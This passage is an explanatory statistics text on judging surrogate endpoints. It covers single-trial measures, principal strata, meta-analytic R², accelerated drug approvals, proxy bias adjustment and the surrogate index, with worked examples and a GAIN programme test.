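Since nobody can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect, Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of it the surrogate captures. Let β be the effect of treatment on Y, and β_S the effect that remains after adjustment for S. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β

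Statistical surrogacy implies β_S = 0 and therefore PE = 1. Freedman and colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for PE exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

For the eye trial, the effects are log odds ratios, so PE = (0.66 − 0.36)/0.66 = 0.45. The surrogate explains less than half of the effect, even though interferon had almost the same odds ratio at six months as at one year. But the 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, it would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. PE is unstable because it is divided by β, which a trial rarely measures precisely. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that if we already had a precise estimate of the effect on Y, we would not need a surrogate.

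More seriously, PE is not really a proportion. It exceeds 1 when adjusting for S reverses the sign of the treatment effect, and it is negative when adjusting for S makes the effect larger.

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed to replace PE with two measures. The relative effect, RE = β/α, divides the effect of treatment on Y by its effect on S, which we write as α. If RE is 0.5, an analyst would expect a treatment that raises S by 4 units to raise Y by 2. The adjusted association measures how closely S and Y go together among patients in the same arm. For continuous outcomes it is the correlation ρ between S and Y within arms. Molenberghs and colleagues show that the three measures are then linked:

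PE = λρ / RE

Here λ is the within-arm standard deviation of Y divided by that of S. PE therefore mixes the relation between the treatment effects on S and Y, the relation between patients' values of S and Y, and λ, which has nothing to do with the quality of the surrogate.

Molenberghs and colleagues calculated all three for their five data sets. In macular degeneration, the surrogate was vision at six months and the gold outcome was vision at one year. In the two cancers, the surrogate was survival without progression and the gold outcome was overall survival. In schizophrenia, the surrogate was a detailed symptom scale and the gold outcome was a clinician's overall rating. The brackets give 95% intervals.

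| Data | Proportion explained | Relative effect | Adjusted association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.61 [−0.19, 1.41] | 1.51 [−0.46, 3.49] | 0.74 [0.68, 0.81] |
| Ovarian cancer | 1.34 [0.73, 1.95] | 0.65 [0.36, 0.95] | 0.94 [0.94, 0.95] |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.51 [−4.97, 5.99] | 1.59 [−15.49, 18.67] | 0.73 [0.70, 0.76] |
| Schizophrenia, five trials | 0.81 [0.46, 1.67] | 0.055 [0.01, 0.16] | 0.72 [0.69, 0.75] |
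| Schizophrenia, once or twice daily | −0.94 [unbounded] | −0.03 [unbounded] | 0.74 [0.69, 0.79] |

Two of the five proportions lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The relative effect is easier to interpret but often just as imprecise, because it too depends on two treatment effects. Its size also depends on the units, so the value of 0.055 partly reflects the difference between a 30-item scale and a seven-grade one. Only the adjusted association has a consistently narrow interval. It can help a doctor forecast one patient's outcome, but it gives no information about the treatment's effect on Y, as the earlier example of a uniform side effect showed.

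### Full mediation without statistical surrogacy

The encyclopedia entry explains statistical surrogacy as a claim about pathways: the treatment reaches the outcome by a single route, through S, so once we know S we need nothing else. This reading is natural but mistaken. Chen gives a short counterexample:

S = T + U
Y = S + U

Patients are randomly assigned to treatment (T = 1) or control (T = 0). U is an unobserved characteristic, such as general robustness, that affects both the surrogate S and the outcome Y. The treatment affects Y only through S (full mediation). It raises S by 1 and therefore raises Y by 1.

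| U | S untreated | Y untreated | S treated | Y treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Among untreated patients, Y is always 2S. The treatment raises the average of S from 1 to 2, so an analyst who applies this rule to treated patients will predict that the average of Y rises from 2 to 4. It actually rises from 2 to 3, so the true effect is 1 rather than the predicted 2.

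The rule fails because S carries information about U. An untreated patient with S = 2 must have U = 2, while a treated patient with S = 2 has U = 1 and owes the rest to the drug. In general U = S − T, and substituting this into Y = S + U gives

E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T

At any given surrogate value, treated patients do one unit worse than untreated ones, so statistical surrogacy fails even though the treatment has no direct effect on Y. Learning the rule from both arms together helps only a little. If half the patients are treated and U has a variance of 1, a straight line fitted to everyone has a slope of 1.8, so the predicted effect is 1.8.

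Full mediation implies statistical surrogacy only if S and Y have no unmeasured common cause. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* states more generally that comparing patients with the same S is not equivalent to an experiment that fixes S. Randomising T does not remove confounding between S and Y, because S itself is not randomised.

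Statistical surrogacy can also hold without full mediation. Suppose the treatment has a direct benefit of one unit, so Y = S + U + T. Since U + T = S, Y equals 2S in both arms. The rule learned from untreated patients correctly predicts an effect of 2, even though half of that effect bypasses the surrogate, because the direct benefit happens to cancel the confounding. It would be unwise to count on this coincidence, but it shows that testing for mediation requires evidence about biological pathways, while testing for statistical surrogacy requires evidence about conditional distributions.

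The measures from the previous subsection also give conflicting results in Chen's example. The adjusted effect β_S is −1, so the proportion explained is (1 + 1)/1 = 2, or 200%, yet the relative effect is 1 and the correlation within each arm is perfect. Molenberghs and colleagues had discussed a family of models that includes this one, and wanted to call the situation "perfect" because S and T together predict Y without error. Whether S is a good surrogate here depends on how it is used. Multiplying the effect on S by a relative effect estimated in a full trial gives the right answer, 1, but converting individual surrogate values into predicted outcomes gives 2. The test that Prentice's definition requires is also valid here, because if the treatment raised S by some other amount, Y would rise by the same amount, and neither would change without the other. A surrogate can therefore meet the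 definition and still fail the criterion meant to verify it.

### Principal surrogacy

Frangakis and Rubin objected in 2002 that statistical surrogacy compares treated and control patients who have the same surrogate value S. Patients acquire these values after treatment has begun, so the two groups may differ in other ways, as they do in Chen's example. Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by both of their potential surrogate values instead: S(1), the value a patient would have if treated, and S(0), the value the same patient would have if untreated. They called these groups principal strata. Treatment cannot change which stratum a patient belongs to, so comparing treated and control patients within a stratum fairly measures the treatment's effect.

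In their definition, S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on Y among patients whose S it would not change. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call this average causal necessity and add a second requirement, average causal sufficiency. Writing Y(1) and Y(0) for the potential outcomes, and counting Y = 1 as disease, the two are:

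- Necessity: P(Y(1) = 1 | S(1), S(0)) = P(Y(0) = 1 | S(1), S(0)) whenever S(1) = S(0).
- Sufficiency: the same two risks differ whenever S(1) and S(0) are more than some constant C apart.

Gilbert and Hudgens recommend estimating the treatment effect on Y for every pair of surrogate values instead of only checking the two conditions. For a good surrogate, the effect is near zero where S(1) and S(0) are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

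Nobody ever sees both S(1) and S(0) for the same patient. An invented trial with three equally large groups shows how much this matters. The table gives two versions of how the drug changes survival in each group.

| Group | Marker, untreated → treated | Survival, version 1 | Survival, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad → bad | 30% → 30% | 20% → 30% |
| B | bad → good | 30% → 70% | 40% → 60% |
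| C | good → good | 70% → 70% | 70% → 80% |

In version 1, the marker is an ideal principal surrogate because only group B benefits. In version 2, the drug also raises survival by ten percentage points in groups A and C, whose markers it does not change, so necessity fails.

The trial's data are identical in both versions. Control patients with a bad marker are a mixture of A and B, while treated patients with a bad marker all belong to A, and 30% of each group survive. Among patients with a good marker, 70% survive in each arm. Statistical surrogacy therefore holds in both versions, even though necessity fails in one of them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* reports this as one of Frangakis and Rubin's objections to Prentice's criterion. The table also shows that no amount of data on T, S and Y could distinguish the two versions, even for an analyst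 who knew that the drug never worsens anyone's marker.

Additional assumptions can narrow the possibilities, and *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) sets out which ones help. One is that S is the same for everyone without treatment. This is plausible for HIV vaccines, since people on placebo have almost no immune response specific to HIV. S(0) is then a known constant, and the vaccine arm shows the infection risk at each value of S(1). The remaining unknown is how strongly the placebo recipients would have responded to the vaccine.

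Gilbert and Hudgens fill this gap with a design by Dean Follmann. Before the trial begins, investigators measure a characteristic W that predicts the immune response. They learn the relation between W and S(1) in the vaccine arm and use it to predict S(1) in the placebo arm. Randomisation justifies this step, but the method also relies on two assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. First, W must not predict infection among people with the same S(1). Second, the vaccine must not affect which people become infected before investigators measure S, because those people have no usable surrogate value.

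Principal surrogacy does not guarantee Prentice's definition. Gilbert, Gabriel and colleagues (2015), in *Surrogate endpoint evaluation*, show that necessity and a strong form of sufficiency together do not generally guarantee that a surrogate meets this definition or avoids the surrogate paradox. The version of sufficiency given above requires only that the treatment has some effect on Y in patients whose S it changes, so benefits in one stratum may cancel harms in another. The implication does hold in special cases. If necessity holds, the treatment never lowers anyone's S, and every rise in S brings an average benefit, then the treatment improves Y exactly when it improves S. In the vaccine trial that Gilbert and colleagues analysed, the data were consistent with both necessity and sufficiency for an antibody marker, which supported Prentice's definition.

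### The case for each approach

Statistical surrogacy has the advantage of concerning quantities a trial can observe. It is also the condition an analyst needs to predict outcomes from surrogate values without knowing who received the treatment. In the invented trial, the drug raises the share of patients with a good marker from one third to two thirds, and the survival rate is 40 percentage points higher among patients with a good marker. The predicted gain of 13.3 points is correct in both versions of the trial, so an analyst can estimate the average effect in that trial correctly even where necessity fails.

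Researchers who want to know how a treatment works may prefer to estimate its direct effect, which bypasses S, and its indirect effect, which passes through S. This requires imagining an intervention that sets S to a chosen value, and Wolfson and Henn report the criticism that no such intervention is plausible for many biomarkers. Principal strata avoid this problem because they involve only the surrogate values that treatment or control would actually produce. They also identify which patients benefit, and this helps vaccine developers decide what antibody level to aim for.

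This approach relies on assumptions that the trial cannot test. Wolfson and Henn sensibly conclude that a large trial that collects the right baseline data is worth its cost where the assumptions are credible, as with a marker that is absent without treatment. Elsewhere they recommend laboratory experiments and studies of mechanism. The relative effect needs no such assumptions to describe the trial it comes from, but using it for prediction requires an assumption about other trials.

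### Other treatments and other populations

Every criterion in this section applies to one treatment in one group of patients. Statistical surrogacy means that P(Y | S) is the same in this trial's treated and control arms. In a trial of a second drug, P(Y | S) may differ in the treated arm because patients who reach a given S with that drug may have different side effects or a different mix of unobserved characteristics. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials*, which concerns neck-artery wall thickness in statin trials, warns that a marker may meet Prentice's criteria for one intervention and fail them for others.

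Changing the population can break the relation even when the drug stays the same. Suppose a hospital treats only patients from groups A and C of the invented trial. The drug does not change the marker in these patients, so a trial that measured only the marker would find no effect. That conclusion is correct in version 1, but in version 2 the drug raises survival by ten points, so the hospital would reject a drug that works. The original trial satisfied statistical surrogacy exactly, but we cannot tell from its data which version is true.

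The relative effect is similarly limited, because predicting the effect on Y in a new trial requires assuming that the ratio β/α is constant across trials. If each trial's effect on Y is plotted against its effect on S, this assumption puts all trials on a straight line through the origin. Molenberghs describes the single-trial estimate as a regression line "based on one point". Prentice's definition has the same problem. Molenberghs and colleagues note that checking it would take a large number of experiments, each with a test on both the surrogate and the gold outcome.

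## Evidence from many trials and what it predicts about the next one

If many trials have measured both the surrogate S and the gold outcome Y, an analyst can plot each trial's treatment effect on Y against its treatment effect on S and see how closely the points follow a line. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) built a method on this idea in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call such meta-analysis the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

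### The two-level model

The method needs the records of individual patients from several randomised trials. For patient j in trial i, it assumes

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i T_ij + ε_Sij
Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i T_ij + ε_Yij

At the lower level, the treatment T changes the surrogate by α_i and the gold outcome by β_i in trial i. The μ terms are the averages among control patients, and the ε terms are each patient's deviations from the average for their arm. At the upper level, α_i, β_i and the control averages vary from trial to trial around overall means.

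Each level has its own R², a squared correlation between 0 and 1:

- Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_Y. It measures how well a patient's surrogate predicts the same patient's outcome, after allowing for trial and treatment. It is the square of the adjusted association from a single trial.
- Trial-level R² is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i across trials. It measures how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the gold outcome. A fuller version also uses the control patients' average surrogate value as a predictor.

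For a new trial that measures only the surrogate and finds an effect α_0, the model predicts

β_0 = β + (d_ab / d_aa) × (α_0 − α)

Here α and β are the average effects over past trials, d_aa is the variance of α_i across trials, and d_ab is the covariance of α_i and β_i. The true β_0 varies around this prediction with variance (1 − trial-level R²) × d_bb, where d_bb is the variance of β_i. Recruiting more patients does not reduce this variance, because it comes from real differences between trials.

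### Why one R² can be high and the other low

The invented table below shows four trials, each of a different drug, in two diseases.

| Trial | Effect on S, both diseases | Effect on Y, disease 1 | Effect on Y, disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In disease 1, each extra point of S brings one extra point of Y, but the four drugs have side effects that lower every treated patient's Y by 0, 2, 3 and 3 points respectively. Within any arm, S predicts Y perfectly, so the individual-level R² is 1. The trial-level R² is 0 because the drugs' effects on S are uncorrelated with their effects on Y.

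In disease 2, S is a blood marker that fluctuates from day to day. If 90% of its variance within an arm is fluctuation unrelated to Y, the individual-level R² cannot exceed 0.1. The fluctuations average out over thousands of patients, and the effect on Y is always half the effect on S, so the trial-level R² is 1. A trialist could therefore use this marker to predict a drug's effect on Y, even though a doctor could not use it to forecast one patient's outcome.

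Real data can show a similar gap. In one analysis of schizophrenia data presented by Molenberghs, the individual-level measure was 0.39 and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.95).

Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if its individual-level and trial-level R² are both close enough to 1. They argue that a high individual-level R² makes a causal link between S and Y likely, which seems too strong because a common cause, such as general robustness, can produce the same correlation. The trial-level R² is the relevant one for predicting a treatment's effect.

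### Progression and survival in ovarian cancer

The main example in Buyse and colleagues pools four trials that added adriamycin to two other chemotherapy drugs, with 1,194 patients who had advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the logarithm of the time until the cancer progressed, and the gold outcome was the logarithm of survival time. Four trials are too few for a correlation, so the analysts split the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, and they concluded that time to progression can stand in for survival in this disease. They expected only a modest saving in time, because most patients die within a year of progression.

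They also used data from the centres in the two larger trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. In a trial of 274 patients, the effect of 0.25 on the surrogate predicted an effect of 0.17 on survival, and the observed effect was 0.14. In a trial of 125 patients, the predicted effect on survival was 0.10 and the observed effect was 0.03. The predictions were reasonably close, but their standard errors were 0.13 and 0.20, so neither could rule out that the treatment had no effect. When the new trial is small, the prediction is imprecise even if the surrogate is excellent.

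The R² of 0.94 also calls for caution, partly because some centres had as few as two patients. If the healthier patients in a small centre are by chance in the treated arm, both estimated effects rise together, because progression and survival are closely linked in individuals. The estimates can then correlate across centres even if the true effects do not. A version of the model that separates chance from real variation gave a similar value, 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02. Since every centre compared the same two regimens, the result is also weak evidence about any other drug.

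For macular degeneration, the same method gave a clearer result than the single-trial measures, whose intervals were too wide to be useful. The analysis used data from 36 centres to assess vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, both of which Buyse and colleagues judged too low.

The trial-level R² can also depend on which trials an analyst collects. For progression as a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer, Molenberghs lists 0.57 from one analysis and 0.82 and 0.85 from two other data sets. The intervals are wide enough to overlap, so chance or differences in method may explain the gap, but it would be rash to treat any one figure as a fixed property of the surrogate.

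### The surrogate threshold effect

No R² value is an obvious cut-off for a good surrogate. A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, which Molenberghs defines as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the gold outcome.

Suppose the predicted effect on Y is half the effect on S, and effects on Y have a standard deviation of 0.2 across trials. If the trial-level R² is 0.75, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1, and the 95% limits lie 0.196 above and below the prediction. A drug must then raise S by 0.196/0.5 = 0.39 before the lower limit reaches zero. If R² is 0.96, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.04 and the required rise in S to 0.16. If drugs can realistically raise S by only 0.2, a surrogate with an R² of 0.75 is therefore of little use for proving benefit.

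These thresholds assume unlimited data in both the past trials and the new one. Molenberghs also defines versions for a finite set of past trials and a finite new trial, and sampling error makes those thresholds higher.

The limits in this calculation form a prediction interval, the range where the next trial's result is likely to fall. A confidence interval for the average relation across past trials is narrower, and it keeps shrinking as trials accumulate. Hughes and colleagues recommend prediction intervals for surrogates because a surrogate is used to predict the effect in a new trial.

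A high R² also does not guarantee that a treatment's effects on S and Y have the same sign. If β_i = α_i − 0.3 in every trial, the trial-level R² is exactly 1, but a drug that raises S by 0.2 lowers Y by 0.1.

### Baker's five criteria for a new trial

Stuart Baker, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, avoids this problem by forcing the regression line through the origin, so that no effect on S predicts no effect on Y. Swapping the labels "treatment" and "control" then leaves the line unchanged, which matters when one trial compares drug A with B and another compares B with C. This method assumes that the true line passes through the origin.

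Baker sets five criteria for relying on the surrogate in a new trial:

- An acceptable sample size multiplier. This is the number of patients needed to detect the effect on Y through the surrogate, divided by the number needed to detect it directly. With a multiplier of 1.6, a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients needs 1,600, and the investigators must decide whether the earlier answer is worth it.
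- A prediction separation score above 1. The score is the range of predicted effects over the past trials divided by the width of the prediction interval in the middle of that range. Above 1, the intervals at the two extremes do not overlap, so the surrogate can at least distinguish the weakest treatments from the strongest.
- A similar biological mechanism. The new treatment should work in the same way as the treatments in the past trials.
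- Similar later treatment. If patients now receive a new drug when their scans show tumour growth, past data on how growth affects survival no longer apply.
- A low risk of serious harm after investigators have measured the surrogate.

An analyst can calculate the multiplier and the separation score from past trials, but mechanism, later treatment and late harm require medical judgement about the new trial, whatever the R². In the arrhythmia trial described earlier, every randomised patient had shown a good response on the surrogate before the excess deaths. Baker would relax some of the criteria for an exploratory study, but not for a trial meant to change medical practice.

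### The assumption that the next trial resembles the past ones

Baker's criteria on mechanism, later treatment and late harm guard against violations of an assumption that analysts often leave unstated. Stijven and Gilbert state explicitly that the available trials are assumed to be independent random draws from a population of trials, and that conclusions about the surrogate hold only for future trials from the same population.

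In their own application, antibody markers serve as surrogates for symptomatic COVID-19, and the population is every late-stage vaccine trial that someone could have run in 2020 and 2021. They admit that this population is vague, but the method requires them to specify one. A high trial-level R² could justify using antibodies as the main outcome in another trial of that kind, but not for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against a different variant of the virus.

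The sample size that matters for this assumption is the number of trials. Stijven and Gilbert had six independent trials, which give a poor picture of the population of trials however many people each one enrolled. Trials are also not a random sample, because companies choose which drugs to test and online platforms choose which experiments to keep running.

Buyse and colleagues argue that differences in patients, designs and treatments across past trials increase confidence in a surrogate if the relation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome stays constant. This is a good reason to prefer an R² of 0.8 from twenty different drugs over one of 0.94 from fifty centres that all tested the same drug. Even varied trials can't show whether the relation holds for a treatment that works by a mechanism none of them included.

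### The record of surrogate-based drug approvals

Drug regulators often have to act before evidence of this kind exists. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or the drug can lose its approval for that use. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the usual surrogates are tumour response and progression-free survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that these surrogates are weakly to moderately associated with overall survival or quality of life.

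Trials have shown longer survival for fewer than half of the accelerated cancer drug approvals that the FDA had converted to regular approval by 2021. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials behind these approvals. At conversion, 25 of the trials (32%) had shown that patients lived longer, while the other 52 again relied on surrogates. After a median of five more years, a survival benefit had emerged for only 7 more uses, bringing the total to 42%. Nine trials (12%) had shown better quality of life at conversion, and four more did so later. The figures leave out the failures because they cover only approvals that the FDA considered confirmed.

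Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received early access to a cancer drug through 90 accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 45% received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

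The results also depend on what counts as confirmation. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them to regular approval, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and the remaining 15% still had trials under way. Outside cancer, a study of 50 products reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that 38% had gained regular approval, 6% had been withdrawn and 56% still had accelerated status.

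Regulators defend the pathway on its speed and its results. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that FDA staff reviewed the pathway's first 25 years and found a confirmed clinical benefit for more than half of the accelerated cancer approvals. That share is higher than the survival figures, largely because the FDA also accepts surrogates as confirmation. The argument from speed is stronger. Imatinib greatly improved outcomes in chronic myeloid leukaemia, and patients would have waited longer for it under the ordinary rules. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for most of the accelerated solid-tumour drugs studied, patients did better than those on existing treatments. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and comparisons outside randomised trials may reflect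 differences between the patients.

The low rate of proven survival benefit suggests that regulators often never learn whether the surrogate was right. It does not mean that the surrogate was wrong in all the other cases. A confirmatory trial that measures only surrogates cannot show longer survival. Even when a trial measures survival, later treatments can hide a real benefit, especially in slow-growing cancers.

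This gap may be widening. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 FDA approvals of cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. The share based mainly on overall survival fell from 40% in the first five years to 18.7% in the last five, while the share based on tumour response rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most recent surrogate-based approvals were regular approvals, which do not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval does. Fewer confirmatory trials also mean fewer pairs of effects on S and Y for estimating a trial-level R².

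### A random-bias model for experiments

Online platforms have many more past experiments than trialists do, but they often keep only summary results. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) describes a method that needs only those summaries. It applies to any set of past domains, such as experiments, periods or groups of users, that have both a proxy and a gold-standard estimate.

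Let θ_k be the true gold quantity in domain k, such as an average outcome or a treatment effect, and θ*_k the value that the proxy would give with unlimited data. The model treats the bias of the proxy as a random draw:

θ*_k − θ_k ~ Normal(ρ, γ²)

The proxy is too high by ρ on average, and its bias varies between domains with standard deviation γ. (ρ is not a correlation here.)

To estimate ρ, the analyst subtracts the gold estimate from the proxy estimate in each past domain and averages the differences. The variance of these differences overstates γ² because it includes sampling error, so the analyst subtracts the average sampling variance. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.036 and a typical sampling error of 0.02, γ is √(0.036² − 0.02²), or about 0.03. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the analyst sets γ to zero, which means only that the data are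 too noisy to show any variation in bias.

In a new domain with a proxy estimate θ̂* and standard error σ, the adjusted 95% interval is

θ̂* − ρ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + γ²)

Suppose the proxy estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.01, and past domains give ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.03. The ordinary interval is 0.10 ± 0.020, or 0.080 to 0.120. The adjusted interval is 0.08 ± 0.062, or 0.018 to 0.142, about three times as wide. Unlimited proxy data would narrow it only to 0.021 to 0.139, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from γ.

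Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tested the method on two real data sets. In one, a text classifier estimated the share of toxic comments on 25 news sites. In the other, predicted long-term outcomes were used as proxies for the real ones in a collection of controlled experiments. They hid the gold labels of one domain at a time and checked whether the proxy interval overlapped the interval from the gold labels.

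| Data | Overlap, unadjusted | Overlap, adjusted | Width, unadjusted | Width, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 64% | 96% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Long-term experiments | 68% | 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The widths are multiples of the gold interval's width. Overlap is a more lenient test than coverage, since two intervals can overlap even if the proxy interval misses the true value. The unadjusted intervals failed even this test about a third of the time. The adjustment fixes that but makes the intervals much wider. The gold outcome would give an interval 2.9 times as wide with roughly an eighth of the users, so in that case the proxy is worth using mainly when it is important not to wait for the gold outcome.

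Coverage can be checked directly in simulations, where the true value is known. Unadjusted proxy intervals covered the truth too rarely in every setting. Correcting the proxy by its average error in the labelled domains helped in small samples, but coverage fell as samples grew because some bias remained. The random-bias adjustment kept coverage more stable. With only five domains, coverage was still sometimes too low because ρ and γ were poorly estimated. Repeatedly resampling the past domains to account for that uncertainty reduced the problem.

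The model assumes that the bias does not depend on the size of the effect. If a proxy typically doubles the true effect, its bias grows with the effect, and the regression of Buyse and colleagues describes the relationship better.

### Coverage on average, but not in each domain

The adjusted interval contains the truth 95% of the time when both the domain and its data are drawn at random. For any one domain, the bias is fixed, and coverage depends on how far the bias is from ρ. For the example (standard error 0.01, ρ = 0.02, γ = 0.03), coverage is as follows.

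| Bias in this domain | Distance from ρ | Coverage of the adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | practically 100% |
| 0.05 | γ | 99.9% |
| 0.08 | 2γ | 58% |
| 0.11 | 3γ | 0.3% |

Coverage averages 95% across domains, but it is nearly perfect in most, where the bias is near ρ, and very poor in a few. Repeating the experiment in one of those few gives the same wrong answer again. Larger samples reduce coverage there further, and with unlimited data the interval in the domain with a bias of 0.08 would never contain the truth. A platform that makes hundreds of decisions can accept this guarantee because it cares about its overall error rate, but the guarantee is less reassuring to someone making a single decision.

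Even the average guarantee fails if the new domain does not come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose an evaluator estimates ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.03 from a judge's scores for other developers' systems, then applies the judge to a system from the judge's own developer. The adjusted interval would contain the true value only about 4 times in 100 if the standard error is the same and the bias is 0.10, as it was for Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's data. A drug with a new mechanism, or a product change unlike any tested before, raises the same problem. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct for a drastic change in how the proxy relates to the gold outcome.

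One proposal is to give more weight to past domains that are recent or similar to the new one. This helps when the bias drifts slowly or differs between known types of experiment. But the weights always add up to one, so the formula produces an interval even when no past domain resembles the new one.

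## Predicting the gold outcome with a surrogate index learned in other data

Comparing effects across past trials requires trials that recorded the treatment, the surrogate and the gold outcome, and often none exist. An analyst may instead have a new experiment too recent to show the gold outcome, and older records that contain the gold outcome but not the treatment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine the two and what assumptions this requires.

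### Building the index

The older records are the source data (distribution P) and the experiment is the target (distribution Q). S is usually a set of several short-term outcomes, and X holds features recorded before treatment. The method has three steps:

- In the source data, fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction, m(s, x) = E_P[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
- In the experiment, calculate m(S, X) for every participant and use it in place of the missing Y.
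- Compare the average index in the treated and control arms, adjusting for X if the chance of treatment depended on it.

Suppose a training programme raises the share of people in work after one year from 50% to 60%. In older records, 70% of those in work after one year are also in work after five years, compared with 40% of the rest. The average index is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% for treated participants and 55% for controls, so the predicted five-year effect is three percentage points.

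With several surrogates and a linear model, the predicted effect on the gold outcome is the sum of the effects on the surrogates, each multiplied by that surrogate's regression coefficient. This is useful when, for example, a class-size reform raises reading scores but lowers maths scores, because the source data determine how much each score counts.

### What each assumption is for

The method relies on three assumptions:

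- Unconfounded treatment: in the experiment, people with the same X receive the treatment independently of their potential outcomes, and every type of person has some chance of being in either arm. Randomisation guarantees this.
- Statistical surrogacy: in the experiment, the treatment carries no further information about Y once S and X are known.
- Comparability: Y has the same distribution given S and X in both datasets, and every combination of S and X in the experiment also occurs in the source data.

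To see where each one enters, take the average outcome if everyone were treated, E_Q[Y(1)].

- Unconfounded treatment lets us use treated participants to represent everyone with the same X: E_Q[Y(1)] = E_Q[ E_Q[Y | T = 1, X] ].
- The inner term is always an average over surrogate values: E_Q[Y | T = 1, X] = E_Q[ E_Q[Y | S, T = 1, X] | T = 1, X ].
- Surrogacy lets us drop the treatment from the prediction: E_Q[Y | S, T = 1, X] = E_Q[Y | S, X].
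- Comparability lets us learn that prediction elsewhere: E_Q[Y | S, X] = E_P[Y | S, X] = m(S, X).

Doing the same for the control arm and subtracting gives the identification formula:

effect on Y = E_Q[ E_Q[m(S, X) | T = 1, X] − E_Q[m(S, X) | T = 0, X] ]

An analyst can estimate everything on the right-hand side, but Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot be used to test the assumptions, essentially because they never include both the treatment and the gold outcome for the same person. Earlier work on surrogates usually assumed comparability without stating it. Comparability is only one of several stability assumptions an analyst might make, and it generally fails under label shift.

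### The GAIN test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. A randomised trial began in the late 1980s, and researchers followed the participants for nine years (36 quarters). Athey and colleagues used Riverside, with 4,405 treated participants and 1,040 controls, as the new experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. The source data covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with their treatment status hidden.

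The main gold outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person had a job. The surrogates were employment, earnings and receipt of aid in the first few quarters. In the full Riverside data, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a simpler approach, which assumes that the long-term effect equals the effect observed so far.

| Quarters observed | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
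|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of surrogates, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect seven and a half years early, with a 35% lower standard error. The effect measured over those six quarters was nearly twice the true effect. For earnings, the true effect was $249 a quarter, the six-quarter index predicted $239, and the effect measured over the six quarters was $327.

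The test was easier than a typical application in two ways. The six surrogate quarters were part of the 36-quarter outcome and contributed about 30% of the total effect. The source data came from the same programme, state and period. However, Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more weight on training.

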